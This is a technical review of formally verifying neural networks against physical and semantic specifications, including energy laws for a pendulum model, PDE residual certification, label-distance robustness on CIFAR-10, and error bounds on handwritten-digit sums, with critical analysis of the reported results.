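Suppose F contains the product pq, where p lies in [l, u] and q lies in [l′, u′]. Neither p − l nor q − l′ can be negative, so

(p − l)(q − l′) ≥ 0, which gives pq ≥ l′p + lq − ll′.

Replacing pq with a new variable P makes the inequality linear, though P no longer has to equal the product. Using the upper ends of the ranges in the same way gives one more lower bound and two upper bounds on P. Together with the first inequality, these are the McCormick inequalities.

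A square can do a little better. The curve p² is convex, so the condition s ≥ p² already describes a convex set, and the new variable s needs relaxing only from above. The tightest convex upper bound is the secant, the straight line between the two ends of the curve:

s ≤ (l + u)p − lu.

The secant exceeds the square by (p − l)(u − p). If the interval has midpoint c and half-width r, this equals r² − (p − c)², which is at most r². Halving the interval's width therefore cuts the worst error to a quarter.

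The absolute-value network from earlier shows the effect. The triangle relaxation could not prove the claim y² ≤ x² + 0.5 on the whole range [−1, 1], but it can prove it on the smaller box of inputs within 0.4 of x = 0.5. These inputs are all positive, so the relaxed network gives exactly y = x. The secant overestimates y² by at most 0.4² = 0.16 and the lower bound on x² is exact, so F = y² − x² − 0.5 is at most 0.16 − 0.5 = −0.34.

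For a general quadratic function F, Qin and colleagues collect the constant 1, the inputs and the outputs in one vector α. Every product of two entries of α is an entry of the matrix ααᵀ. They replace this matrix with a matrix variable X, which makes F a linear function of X. They then require the entries of X to satisfy the McCormick inequalities and its diagonal entries to satisfy the secant bound.

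They also add a semidefinite constraint, vᵀ(X − ααᵀ)v ≥ 0 for every vector v, so the value X gives for the square of any weighted sum of the variables can't be less than the real square. This matters when F mixes products and squares. For example, F = −(x − y)² is never positive. But with both variables in [−r, r], the separate inequalities for xy, x² and y² allow 2xy − x² − y² to reach 2r², because at x = y = 0 they let the stand-in for xy be as large as r². Applying the semidefinite constraint to x − y restores the exact bound of zero.

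The constraint turns the problem into a semidefinite program, which takes much longer to solve. Qin and colleagues solved linear programs for image classifiers with up to 860,000 parameters in about 3 to 10 seconds per example, while their pendulum network has 120 parameters.

### The pendulum experiment

Qin and colleagues used the physics simulator MuJoCo to simulate a damped pendulum half a meter long. They recorded 90,000 pairs of states a tenth of a second apart and kept 27,000 for testing. The network has two layers. Its inputs are the cosine and sine of the pendulum's angle, and the angular velocity divided by 10. A perturbation radius of 0.02 therefore allows changes of about 1 centimeter in each direction in the pendulum's position and 0.2 radians per second in its angular velocity.

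The network has only three inputs, few enough to compare the verifier with a brute-force search over a grid of 239,000 points. At a radius of 0.02, the search found that the law held in the neighborhoods of 73.98% of the test states, and the verifier proved it for 70.00%, a gap of about 4 percentage points. At a radius of 0.06, the gap grew to 22.05 percentage points. The verifier ran about ten times faster than the grid search, and its advantage would grow with more state variables because the size of a grid grows exponentially with their number.

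A grid checks only its own points, although Qin and colleagues treat it as exact. Without a bound on how much F can change between neighboring points, 73.98% is strictly an upper estimate of the true share. If the true share is lower, the verifier's 70.00% is slightly better than it looks.

The boxes also contain states that no pendulum can reach. The rod fixes the distance between the weight and the pivot, so the squares of the cosine and sine must add up to 1. But a box around a test state includes states where the rod would be slightly too long or too short. A violation at one of these states counts against the network, although it would never matter in use.

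The gap widens roughly as the secant bound predicts. Suppose the predicted speed varies about as much as the input speed. At a radius of 0.02, the secant then overestimates the predicted kinetic energy by at most the energy needed to lift the pendulum half a millimeter. At 0.06, the maximum error is nine times as large, equivalent to a lift of about 4.6 millimeters. The triangles in the hidden layer also get looser as the box grows.

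Qin and colleagues removed the semidefinite constraint to test how much it helps. Including it raised the share of test states for which the verifier proved consistency with the law by 0.9 percentage points at radii up to 0.02, and by 4.8 points at larger radii. They conclude that relaxations that take little compute are often good enough when the input set is small.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the measured gain is odd because it should be zero for this specification. The energy formula contains the squares ω² and ω′² but no product of two different variables. In any solution of the simpler problem, each off-diagonal entry of X can therefore be set to the actual product of its two variables without changing F or violating the McCormick inequalities. X − ααᵀ then becomes a diagonal matrix with no negative entries, which satisfies the semidefinite constraint, so both problems must have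 the same maximum. The gain may come from the implementation, for example if the simpler version used a few tangent lines in place of the curve p², as Qin and colleagues did for exponentials.

### Does a higher verified share mean a better model?

Qin and colleagues trained two pendulum networks, model B only to predict the next state and model A with two added penalties. One penalty was for any difference between the predicted and the correct energy of the next state, and the other was for any predicted increase in energy. Model A had the larger one-step error on test data, 0.072 against 0.054. But at a radius of 0.06, the verifier proved the energy law for 64.16% of the test states with model A, compared with 34.53% with model B.

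They then ran each network for 200 steps, or 20 seconds of motion, feeding each prediction back in as the next input. Model A stayed much closer to the simulator, and its pendulum eventually came to rest at the bottom, while model B's kept oscillating. Model B had the lower one-step error, so anyone choosing by that measure would have picked the worse network for this purpose.

This is good evidence that one-step error can miss something important, but much weaker evidence that verification is useful. The second penalty on model A is the positive part of F, so training directly targeted the property that the verifier then measured, and this probably improved the 200-step run too. Counting energy violations at sampled states would likely also have separated the two networks, as would the 200-step run, which takes almost no computation. The comparison also rests on two networks and one plotted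 trajectory.

The verified shares may also exaggerate the difference between the two models. Qin and colleagues say the comparison with the grid used model A, but adding the gap of 22.05 points at radius 0.06 to model A's 64.16% gives 86.21%, more than the 73.98% they found at radius 0.02. This is impossible, since a law that holds throughout a large box also holds in any smaller box inside it. The gap may really describe model B, since adding it to model B's 34.53% gives 56.58%, which is possible. If so, the law holds in the boxes around roughly 57% of the states with model B and at least 64% with model A, and much of the 30-point difference comes from looser bounds on model B.

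Other work supports the more general point that small errors don't guarantee physical consistency. *Physics-constrained neural networks for surrogate modeling of lossless periodic structures* (2026) compares networks that predict how light scatters from a surface that absorbs none of it. An ordinary network and a constrained one had similar prediction errors, but the ordinary one predicted substantial gains and losses of energy. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, found that errors in energy and errors in long simulations rise together across different network designs. Energy is therefore worth checking, even when the check isn't a proof.

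The proofs for model A also do not guarantee its 200-step run. Each covers one step from inside one small box, and the next state may fall outside every box the verifier has checked. A guarantee for the whole run would need a proof that energy does not increase in a step from any state below some energy level. Every step would then end within the region the proof covers. With three state variables, it looks feasible to prove this by splitting the region into small boxes, but Qin and colleagues did not attempt it.

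### Proofs over a whole domain

Two members of the pendulum team, Rudy Bunel and Krishnamurthy Dvijotham, later helped to prove a physical property over a whole domain instead of small boxes around test data. Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, study networks that solve partial differential equations, which relate a quantity's rates of change in time and space. A physics-informed neural network takes a time t and a place x and outputs the quantity u at that point. Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, is a standard test:

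∂u/∂t + u·∂u/∂x − (0.01/π)·∂²u/∂x² = 0.

Substituting the network's output for u gives a left side that is usually not quite zero, and this remainder is called the residual. Training makes the residual small at a finite number of points, but the specification requires its square to stay below a tolerance at every time and place in the domain.

The method, ∂-CROWN, builds on CROWN, a verifier that bounds each neuron between two linear functions of the input. ∂-CROWN extends these bounds to the network's first and second derivatives, layer by layer. The residual also multiplies u by one of its derivatives, and Eiras and colleagues bound this product with the same McCormick inequalities as for the pendulum. The resulting bounds are loose over the full domain, so the method repeatedly splits the region where the proven bound and sampled values are furthest apart. It made about two million splits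 for each residual.

| Equation | Largest squared residual in 10,000 samples | In 1 million samples | Proven upper bound | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.00123 | 0.0180 | 0.103 | 3.2 days |
| Schrödinger | 0.000728 | 0.000767 | 0.00555 | 14 days |
| Allen–Cahn | 10.74 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 8 days |
| Diffusion–sorption | 0.00110 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

The last row is for a network that other researchers had published for an equation used to model contaminants in groundwater. The network looked accurate on ten thousand random samples, but a million samples revealed an enormous error. Denser sampling was enough to find this error, and the proof then showed that no error was much larger, but nobody can know beforehand how many samples are enough.

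These proofs took days or weeks on a laptop, whereas training the Burgers network took about 13 minutes. Simpler bounds would not have helped, because within 10,000 seconds interval bound propagation could only bound the Burgers residual by 2,780, while ∂-CROWN reached a bound of 13.

A network with a small residual can still be far from the true solution, depending on the equation. For u′ = λu, a network that starts at the right value but has a residual of up to ε can have an error as large as ε(e^(λT) − 1)/λ at time T. For λ = 1, this is 1.7ε at T = 1, but about 22,000ε at T = 10. For λ = −1, the error never exceeds ε, because the equation damps earlier errors.

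Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers*, work out such factors for several equations and multiply them by proven bounds on the residual and on errors at the start and the boundaries. For a wave equation, they proved that the error was at most 0.00047, and the actual error was about 0.00025. Checking the residual took about 35 minutes. The bounds were much looser for the Van der Pol oscillator, a system that feeds energy into small swings and damps large ones. In its hardest setting, the proven bound reached 0.23, while the actual error was about 0.001.

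Tanaka and Yatabe (2026), in *Learn and Verify*, avoid the growth factor. For an equation u′ = f(t, u), they train two extra networks, one meant to lie below the true solution and one above it. The lower function must start no higher than the solution, and its slope must never exceed f evaluated at the function's own current value. The upper function must meet the reverse conditions. If both meet their conditions, the solution lies between them. They check the conditions at every time in the range using interval arithmetic, splitting the range where necessary and rounding outward so that rounding errors can't invalidate the proof. Their definitions cover a single first-order equation, so the method would need to be extended for a pendulum, whose state includes both position and speed.

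One-sided properties like the pendulum's energy law can be easier to prove. Engineers use a Lyapunov function, a generalized energy that must fall as the system moves, to prove that a system is stable. Liu (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions*, shows that bounding the residual on one side is enough to prove that a learned function is a valid Lyapunov function, even if it is not close to the exact solution of the equation the network was trained to solve.

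Other researchers have returned to checking physical properties directly. *Can We Formally Verify Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) translates small Fourier neural operators, networks that predict how a whole field such as temperature evolves, into exact logical constraints. A solver can then check properties such as positivity or conservation over a continuous set of inputs. This avoids loose relaxations but has so far covered only small networks.

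### Building the law into the network

As with monotonicity, one can often design a network that obeys the law automatically. The best-known design comes from *Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2019). The network outputs a single number H, which plays the role of energy, for given positions q and momenta p. The model then computes the motion from the slopes of H:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

Along this motion, H changes at the rate (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q), which is zero whatever the network has learned. H therefore stays constant from every starting state, and no verifier is needed to prove it.

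A real pendulum loses energy to friction, however, so a network built to conserve energy follows the wrong law. Seabourne and Cicirello tested the effect of this on simulated double pendulums, whose motion is chaotic. Even with friction at only 5% of a realistic level, where the average frictional torque was about 1/50,000 of the gravitational torque, a network that conserved energy exactly did no better than one with no physics built in.

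Their own design, the dissipative Lagrangian neural network, guarantees the one-sided law instead. One part learns the kinetic and potential energy, and another learns a friction force −Dv, where v is the velocity. The second part outputs a triangular matrix L with positive entries on its diagonal, and the model sets D = LLᵀ, which makes vᵀDv positive whenever the system moves. Without outside forces, the learned energy falls at the rate vᵀDv, so it can never rise.

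At realistic friction, the dissipative model's predictions for a simulated double pendulum stayed accurate for an average of 4.16 seconds out of 5. A version with an unrestricted friction force lasted 3.88 seconds, a network with no built-in physics 3.28 seconds, and the exactly conserving network 1.59 seconds. When trained on only five recordings of a real double pendulum, all four did worse and differed less, lasting between 1.48 and 1.75 seconds. The network without built-in physics occasionally predicted wildly unstable motion, which the dissipative model never did.

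These guarantees apply only to an energy the network has learned, whereas Qin and colleagues verify the real formula. Gruver and colleagues explain how the learned and real energies can differ. Training compares motions, which depend only on the slopes of the energy function. An error of 0.01 in the slope is hard to notice, but over a distance of 100 it adds up to an error of 1 in the energy. In their experiments, Hamiltonian networks conserved the true energy no better than unconstrained networks with the same prediction error. They attribute most of the advantage of Hamiltonian networks to a simpler assumption, that forces change only an object's velocity and the velocity then changes its position.

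*GENERIC-FNO* (2026) reports an extreme case in which the model conserved its learned energy to machine precision in a long simulation of heat flow, but the physical energy did not settle at its correct value. The paper warns against treating such precision as a sign of correctness in safety-critical engineering.

The guarantee can also disappear when a computer runs the model in discrete steps. Consider a frictionless spring with x′ = v and v′ = −x, whose energy is proportional to x² + v². The simplest simulation method changes each variable at its current rate for a short time s, which multiplies the energy by exactly 1 + s² at each step. With s = 0.1, the energy grows more than sevenfold in 200 steps, although the equations conserve it. Better integration methods make this error far smaller but do not necessarily remove it. In *Learning Dissipative Dynamics with Dissipativity-by-Construction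 Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, Luong and Moon (2026) therefore restrict the weights of a network that predicts the next state directly, so that the guarantee applies to the steps the computer takes. Qin and colleagues' proofs also concern these steps. But the energy-like function in Luong and Moon's guarantee is again learned.

When engineers know which quantity is conserved, they can correct the network's output to conserve it. *Physics-Constrained Neural Surrogate for Domain Growth Prediction in Systems with Conserved Kinetics* (2026) does this for a mixture of two substances that separate over time. The method adjusts each prediction to keep the overall proportions constant, and the model stayed accurate over long runs. When the researchers replaced the correction with a penalty during training, the proportions drifted and accuracy fell sharply. Model A's energy penalties are also this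 weaker type of constraint.

A similar correction would be possible for the pendulum. Whenever the network predicts too much energy, the program could reduce the predicted speed until the energy matches that of the current state. If the predicted height alone requires more energy than that, the program would have to lower the height too. This needs only the formula already in the specification, and it would enforce the law in every state, including those for which the verifier found no proof, but it would not make the predictions accurate. A network that needs frequent correction has probably learned the motion badly, and the corrected output would hide this from anyone who checked only the energy.

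## Label distance: proving that mistakes stay among related classes

Ordinary robustness counts every wrong label as a failure, although some mistakes matter far more than others. A self-driving car should probably slow down for both dogs and cats, so confusing the two changes little. But if it mistakes a tree for another car, it may brake or swerve for no reason.

Qin and colleagues tell such mistakes apart by giving each pair of labels a distance d(i, j), which should be small for a harmless confusion and large for a serious one. For an image x with true label i, the network's softmax turns the logits into a probability P(j|x) for each label j. The expected semantic distance is the average distance from the true label, weighted by these probabilities:

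Σⱼ d(i, j) P(j|x).

The specification requires this average to stay at or below a threshold ε for every image in a small box around x.

Qin and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with ten labels, four for vehicles and six for animals. They took the distances between labels from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. WordNet's path similarity between two words is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of links between them, and the distance is 1/3 minus this similarity. An airplane is 0.17 from a ship, 0.22 from a truck, 0.27 from a bird and 0.28 from a cat.

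### From probabilities to exponentials

Take a photograph of an airplane, and suppose that only airplane, truck and bird have any probability. Let a, t and b be their logits. With the threshold of 0.23 that Qin and colleagues used, the specification is

(0.22eᵗ + 0.27eᵇ) / (eᵃ + eᵗ + eᵇ) ≤ 0.23.

The denominator is always positive, so we can multiply both sides by it without changing whether the inequality holds. Collecting terms gives

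F = −0.23eᵃ − 0.01eᵗ + 0.04eᵇ ≤ 0.

For any number of labels, F is the sum of (dⱼ − ε)·exp(yⱼ), where yⱼ is the logit of label j and dⱼ is that label's distance from the true label. F no longer contains a ratio, and each exponential depends on a single logit. This makes the specification convex-relaxable, like the pendulum's energy law.

The verifier computes a lower and an upper bound on each logit, then replaces each exponential with a new variable α. A secant of the exponential curve bounds α from above, as with the squares in the pendulum's energy, and several tangents bound α from below. These constraints are all linear, so the whole calculation is a linear program.

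Maximizing F pushes the bird's α up to the secant and the airplane's and truck's α down to the tangents. The secant is exact at both ends of the range, but its error in the middle grows quickly as the range widens. If a logit can vary from −0.1 to 0.1, the secant at zero is 0.5% too high. For a range of −1 to 1 it is 54% too high, and for −3 to 3 it is about ten times the true value. The method therefore needs fairly narrow bounds on the logits.

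Multiplying out the denominator works because only the sign of F matters. Transformers, the networks behind language models, also use softmax in their inner layers, where verification requires bounds on the probabilities themselves. In *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) bound these probabilities with curves instead of straight lines and prove that the curves are tighter than earlier linear bounds. Their best upper bound comes from taking the logarithm of the softmax first, and it had half the error of their other curved bound in numerical tests.

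### What a threshold of 0.23 allows

Qin and colleagues chose 0.23 so that all vehicles count as similar to each other, and so do all animals. The largest distance within either group is 0.22, and the smallest distance between the groups is 0.26. For a network that always puts 100% on one label, the specification therefore means exactly that the label stays in the right group. But real networks spread their probability over several labels, and the results can then be strange. For the airplane photograph:

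| Airplane | Truck | Bird | Expected distance | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 80% | 0.216 | holds |
| 10% | 0% | 90% | 0.243 | fails |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.220 | holds |
| 0% | 75% | 25% | 0.233 | fails |

If the network splits its probability between bird and airplane, the property fails only when bird gets more than about 85%, so a network can classify the airplane as a bird with 80% probability and still pass. But if the split is between bird and truck, the property fails when bird gets more than 20%, even when the predicted label is a vehicle.

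A network that ignores the image and gives each of the ten labels a probability of 10% also passes. Its expected distance is below 0.23 for every label, including about 0.19 for a bird and 0.225 for an airplane. This network would have a verification bound of 100% at any perturbation radius despite being useless, so the property is meaningful only alongside a measure of accuracy.

The specification provides only a weak guarantee for a self-driving car. Every distance between the two groups is at least 0.26, so a network that satisfies the specification never gives the wrong group more than 0.23/0.26, or about 88%, of the probability.

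The WordNet distances are also questionable. Automobile and truck are two links apart, which makes their distance 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, so confusing them carries no penalty. Bird and frog are three links apart, at a distance of 0.08, and cat and dog are four links apart, at 0.13, so mistaking a bird for a frog counts as a smaller error than mistaking a cat for a dog. The number of links depends on how finely WordNet's editors divided each part of the hierarchy, which has little to do with how serious a mistake is.

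Both problems can be fixed, though, because the method works with any distances. One could set every distance within a group to 0 and every distance between groups to 1. The expected distance would then equal the total probability on the wrong group, so a threshold of 0.5 would limit that probability to one half.

### The CIFAR-10 experiment

The largest network that Qin and colleagues verified has 860,000 parameters, in four convolutional and three linear layers. The linear program took about 3 to 10 seconds per image on a desktop machine. For changes of up to 6 steps per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255, the gap between the verification and adversarial bounds stayed under 0.9 percentage points.

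This gap is much smaller than the pendulum's, which reached 22 points, probably partly because Qin and colleagues trained the network with a method from Wong and Kolter that makes ordinary robustness easier to prove. They note that networks from standard training are generally hard to verify. The small gap is good evidence that the softmax relaxation itself adds little looseness, but only for networks trained with a method like Wong and Kolter's.

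They also compared two networks with similar accuracy. The verifier proved the semantic specification for 93.5% of test images with model A and 84.3% with model B, at a radius they do not give. To check whether this difference was meaningful, they blended photographs of an airplane, a ship and a truck in varying proportions and colored each blend by its predicted label. Since all three photographs show vehicles, a sensible classifier should label most of the blends as vehicles. Model A did this more consistently than model B, which labeled larger areas as animals.

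I would not put much weight on these pictures.

They cover only a couple of hand-picked blends, and most points in them lie far outside the small boxes that the proofs cover. The verified shares are also hard to interpret, because a network can pass just by lacking confidence, as the one that gives every label 10% does. Neither network learned anything about semantic distance in training. Model A just had a heavier penalty for lacking ordinary robustness, which may have made it less confident in general.

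### Checking labels instead of probabilities

If only the predicted label matters to the rest of the system, the softmax is unnecessary. To prove that no small change makes the classifier call an airplane a bird, a verifier can check whether the bird's logit can exceed those of all four vehicles. It maximizes a number s under the condition that s is at most y_bird − yₖ for each vehicle k. This is a linear program, and if its maximum is negative, bird can never be the predicted label. If the maximum is also negative for each of the other five animals, the label stays among the vehicles.

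*Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) uses a simpler and stricter version, which requires the true label to outscore every harmful one. An engineer fills in a cost matrix with the harm of mistaking each label for each other label, and the verifier ignores every pair whose entry is zero. This version is stricter because, for an image of an airplane, it fails when truck scores highest, bird second and airplane third, even though the prediction is still a vehicle.

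Zhang and Evans also train for the property. Their loss function adds a penalty, based on the triangle relaxation, for each harmful label that the verifier cannot rule out, and the penalty grows with the cost. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2 steps per pixel, they compared this with training for robustness against all mistakes:

| Harmful mistake | Proved, ordinary robust training | Proved, cost-sensitive training |
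|---|---|---|
| Animal becomes vehicle | 83.3% | 92.6% |
| Vehicle becomes animal | 87.9% | 92.0% |

Classification error also fell, from 31.8% to about 27%, probably because the network no longer had to separate cats from dogs as firmly. However, each row needed its own network. These shares are close to the 93.5% that Qin and colleagues reported, and the property here is easier to state and uses only linear specifications.

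Both approaches need the true label, which nobody knows when the classifier is in use. Leino and Fredrikson avoid this need in *Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) by certifying a set of labels. Their classifier may answer "hamster or mouse" if no small change can bring any other label into the top two, and if both labels belong to the same approved group. Otherwise it declines to answer. The proof uses a limit on how fast the difference between two logits can change. Suppose mouse's logit exceeds truck's by 3 and their difference can change by at most 10 per unit of distance. Within a distance of 0.141, the difference changes by at most 1.41, so truck can't overtake mouse. This check takes little more computation than an ordinary prediction.

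They applied it to CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels in 20 groups of five. For changes within a Euclidean distance of 0.141, the share of images with a correct certified answer rose from 28.1% to 32.3% when the answer could be a set of labels from one group. Some increase was inevitable because the new criterion is looser, and the classifier still declined to answer for 59.9% of images. Qin and colleagues use CIFAR-100's hierarchy to motivate their work, with hamster and mouse as examples of small mammals, but do not test it.

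One network could certify any set of up to five labels. Its training used no information about the groups of related classes, yet 78% of the sets it certified fell within a single group. Classes that are hard to separate robustly often seem to be ones that people consider related.

### Randomized smoothing

Convex relaxations become too loose or too slow for large image networks, and much of the later work on related labels uses randomized smoothing instead. This method adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common label. After a small change to the image, the distribution of noisy copies still overlaps heavily with the original one, so the share of each label can't change much.

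Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, give the standard formula for the distance within which the answer can't change:

r = (σ/2)·[Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)].

Here σ is the spread of the noise, p₁ is the share of the most common label, and p₂ is the share of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels noisy copies of an airplane image as airplane 80% of the time, truck 18% and bird 2%. Then the radius r is 0.44. But if bird is the only harmful label, Xin and colleagues can use its 2% in place of the runner-up's 18%, which raises the radius to 0.72.

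Unlike the earlier proofs, this guarantee covers the smoothed classifier rather than the original network, and it is statistical because the method estimates the shares from a sample. Good estimates typically take 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per image, according to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026). Useful radii also usually require a network trained on noisy images.

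In return, the method treats the network as a black box and works on larger networks. Xin and colleagues compared their method with that of Zhang and Evans on one harmful confusion in CIFAR-10. The certified shares were similar, at 93.5% and 92.4%, but overall accuracy was 80.9% for Xin and colleagues' method and 61.2% for Zhang and Evans's. Xin and colleagues also classified photographs of skin lesions, setting the cost of calling a malignant lesion benign ten times as high as the reverse. Their method certified 34.4% of cost-sensitive images, compared with 21.1% for the best training method that ignored costs. However, the classifier detected only 41.3% of malignant lesions even without an attack.

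Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, apply the idea to networks that label every pixel of a scene. The earlier method does not certify a pixel whose label keeps switching under noise. Their method can certify a pixel that switches between car and truck as "vehicle" instead. A first batch of noisy copies determines how coarse each pixel's label should be, and a separate batch tests whether that label is stable, because reusing the first batch would invalidate the statistics.

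On street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, the share of pixels without a certificate fell from 7.3% to 5.2%. On COCO-Stuff, which has 171 classes, it fell from 21.7% to 14.2%. Coarse labels are less informative, so Anani and colleagues also use a score that gives a correct label less credit the more classes it covers. For example, a correct label that covers 5 of 100 classes gets 0.65 of a point. This score rose only slightly, from 0.89 to 0.90 on Cityscapes and from 0.52 to 0.54 on COCO-Stuff. It may understate the value of coarse labels for a car that only needs to know whether a patch of road is drivable.

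Falling back on a coarser label is also useful when there is no attacker. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) tests a classifier that reports a specific label when it is confident, a broader group when it is less confident, and nothing informative otherwise. Conformal risk control uses labeled data to set the confidence levels for these choices so that the average error on similar new data stays below a chosen limit. It gives no guarantee for the worst change to a particular image.

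### Building the hierarchy into the network

Some classifiers output labels at several levels at once, such as "stomach" and "gastrointestinal system" for an X-ray, and these labels can contradict each other. *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2020) prevents this with a final layer that sets each label's score to the highest score among the label itself and everything below it in the hierarchy. The score for "gastrointestinal system" is then never lower than the score for "stomach", so the network can't predict "stomach" without also predicting "gastrointestinal system". As with monotone architectures, this holds for every input without a verifier.

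The new layer requires a change in training. Suppose an X-ray shows the gastrointestinal system but not the stomach, and the network initially scores the system 0.1 and the stomach 0.3. The final layer raises the system's score to 0.3. Ordinary training would then increase it further by wrongly raising the stomach's score. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz change the loss so that a label can only get credit from lower labels that are correct. Training then raises the system's score and lowers the stomach's. Their network outperformed earlier ones on 20 datasets. *GHiML* (2026), which uses it to label images of the seabed, still describes it as the predominant framework.

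This guarantee covers only whether the labels agree with each other. An attacker could change "animal, dog" into "vehicle, truck", and the answer would still fit the hierarchy. The rule also allows the network to predict both the respiratory and the gastrointestinal system, as long as it includes the parent of every label it predicts.

Hierarchies can nevertheless make ordinary mistakes less serious. *H²EDL* (2026) describes a skin-lesion classifier in which each specific label depends on the broader categories above it. Its mistakes more often stay within the right broad category, so it is more likely to confuse two kinds of mole than to call a melanoma benign. The paper measures this tendency but does not prove that it holds for every input.

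Robustness to specific labels does not always extend to broader ones. If an ordinary classifier is proven to always output "truck", its output is always a vehicle. But vision-language models compare an image with label names that the user supplies, and comparing it with "vehicle" is a separate calculation from comparing it with "truck". *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) found that models trained to resist attacks on specific labels remained vulnerable to attacks on broader ones. The paper proposes training against attacks at every level of the label hierarchy, which improves resistance to known attacks but does not prove resistance to others.

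## Sums of handwritten digits: errors in the task that uses the network

How much a neural network's mistake matters often depends on how another program uses the output. Qin and colleagues give the example of an accounting system that uses a neural network to read handwritten transactions, then adds up the amounts. Its users care about the total, which is off by 6 if the network reads a 7 as a 1, but only by 1 if it reads the 7 as an 8. Two mistakes in opposite directions can also cancel out. A downstream specification therefore limits the error in the total, whatever misreadings caused it.

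Two DeepMind papers tested this idea on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. The earlier one bounds the largest possible error in the sum, and the later one bounds the expected error.

### The worst error under a shared budget

Dvijotham and colleagues take two images whose digits add up to s. An attacker may change the first image by at most ε₁ and the second by at most ε₂, as long as ε₁ + ε₂ is at most ε. The classifier reports the most likely digit for each image. Dvijotham and colleagues ask how far the sum of the two reported digits can be from s.

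The paper omits the details of this encoding, but linear specifications are enough. For each image and each wrong digit, a verifier can search for the largest radius at which it can prove that the classifier won't report that digit. Suppose the images show a 3 and a 5. The verifier proves that turning the 3 into an 8 takes at least 4 pixel steps, that turning the 5 into a 6 takes at least 3, and that no other mistake is possible within the budget. With a total budget of 6 steps for the two images, the attacker may manage either change but not both, so the sum is wrong by at most 5. With a budget of 7, both changes may be possible, and the bound rises to 6.

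Dvijotham and colleagues tested a sigmoid network with two hidden layers, trained to resist attacks. They plot the proven bound and the best attack for a randomly chosen pair of images and describe the bounds as tight, but a single pair is weak evidence about the rest of the test set.

### The expected error

Qin and colleagues use the classifier's probabilities instead of its reported digits. They treat the system as if it picked each digit at random according to the softmax probabilities, and require the average absolute error of the sum to stay at or below a threshold ε. For two images with true sum s, the specification is

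Σⱼ Σₖ |j + k − s| · P(j|x₁) · P(k|x₂) ≤ ε.

Suppose again that the images show a 3 and a 5. The network gives the first image a 90% chance of being a 3 and a 10% chance of being an 8. It gives the second an 80% chance of being a 5 and a 20% chance of being a 3.

| Digits read | Probability | Error in the sum | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.18 | 2 | 0.36 |
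| 8 and 5 | 0.08 | 5 | 0.40 |
| 8 and 3 | 0.02 | 3 | 0.06 |

The expected error is 0.82, below the threshold of 1 that Qin and colleagues used for two digits. In the last row, the first digit is 5 too high and the second is 2 too low, so the mistakes partly cancel.

The worst error and the expected error can give opposite results. If the network gives a 3 a probability of 51% and an 8 the other 49%, it reports the right digit, but this image adds 2.45 to the expected error when the other digit is certain. If it reads every 5 as a 6 with certainty, the sum of a 3 and a 5 is always wrong, but the expected error is exactly 1 and the specification holds. An accounting system would normally add the most likely digits, so the worst error describes it better.

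Both experiments also add only single digits. In an amount like $7,000, misreading the first digit changes the sum by $1,000 or more. The formula could account for this by multiplying each digit's error by that digit's place value.

### Why each extra digit loosens the bound

Qin and colleagues say only that their softmax relaxation extends to this specification. The natural extension is to multiply both sides by the softmax denominators, as for label distances. Write aⱼ for the first image's logits and bₖ for the second's. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so this gives

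F = Σⱼ Σₖ (|j + k − s| − ε) · exp(aⱼ + bₖ) ≤ 0.

Each exponent is now a sum of two logits, or N logits for N digits. If every logit can vary by 0.5 in either direction, the exponent can vary by 0.5 for one digit, 1 for two, 1.5 for three and 2 for four. The error of the secant that bounds the exponential from above grows much faster. In the middle of the range, the secant is 13% too high for one digit, 54% for two, 135% for three and 276% for four.

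The number of exponentials also grows, from 100 for two digits to 10,000 for four. If each has its own variable in the relaxation, the verifier can overestimate exp(a₃ + b₃) and underestimate exp(a₃ + b₅) at the same time, even though both contain a₃.

The appendix of the paper reports how the gap between the adversarial and verification bounds grows, in percentage points:

| Digits added | Gap at radius 2/255 | Gap at radius 6/255 |
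|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 19.9 |
| 3 | 14.1 | 49.7 |
| 4 | 26.1 | 51.8 |

The main text gives smaller gaps for two digits, under 1.5 points at radius 2/255 and about 13 at 6/255. Both sets of figures are for the same network, but Qin and colleagues do not explain the difference. They suspect that products of softmax probabilities cause the looseness, which fits the calculation above.

At radius 6/255, the gap between the adversarial and verified bounds hardly grows from three to four digits, but only because it is already close to its maximum. Even with unaltered images, the specification holds for just 72.6% of the two-digit examples and 53.3% of the four-digit ones. The adversarial bound for four digits therefore can't exceed 53.3%, so a gap of 51.8 points means the verifier proved the property for at most 1.5% of those examples.

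Proving that the labels stay correct is much easier for this network. Its 15,880 parameters match the number of weights in a network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons. For 68.16% of test images, a verifier can prove that changes of up to 25/255 don't alter the label. For four independent images, it can prove all four labels safe about 22% of the time, and the reported sum is then exactly right. This proof concerns the most likely digits at four times the radius, and it needs no products.

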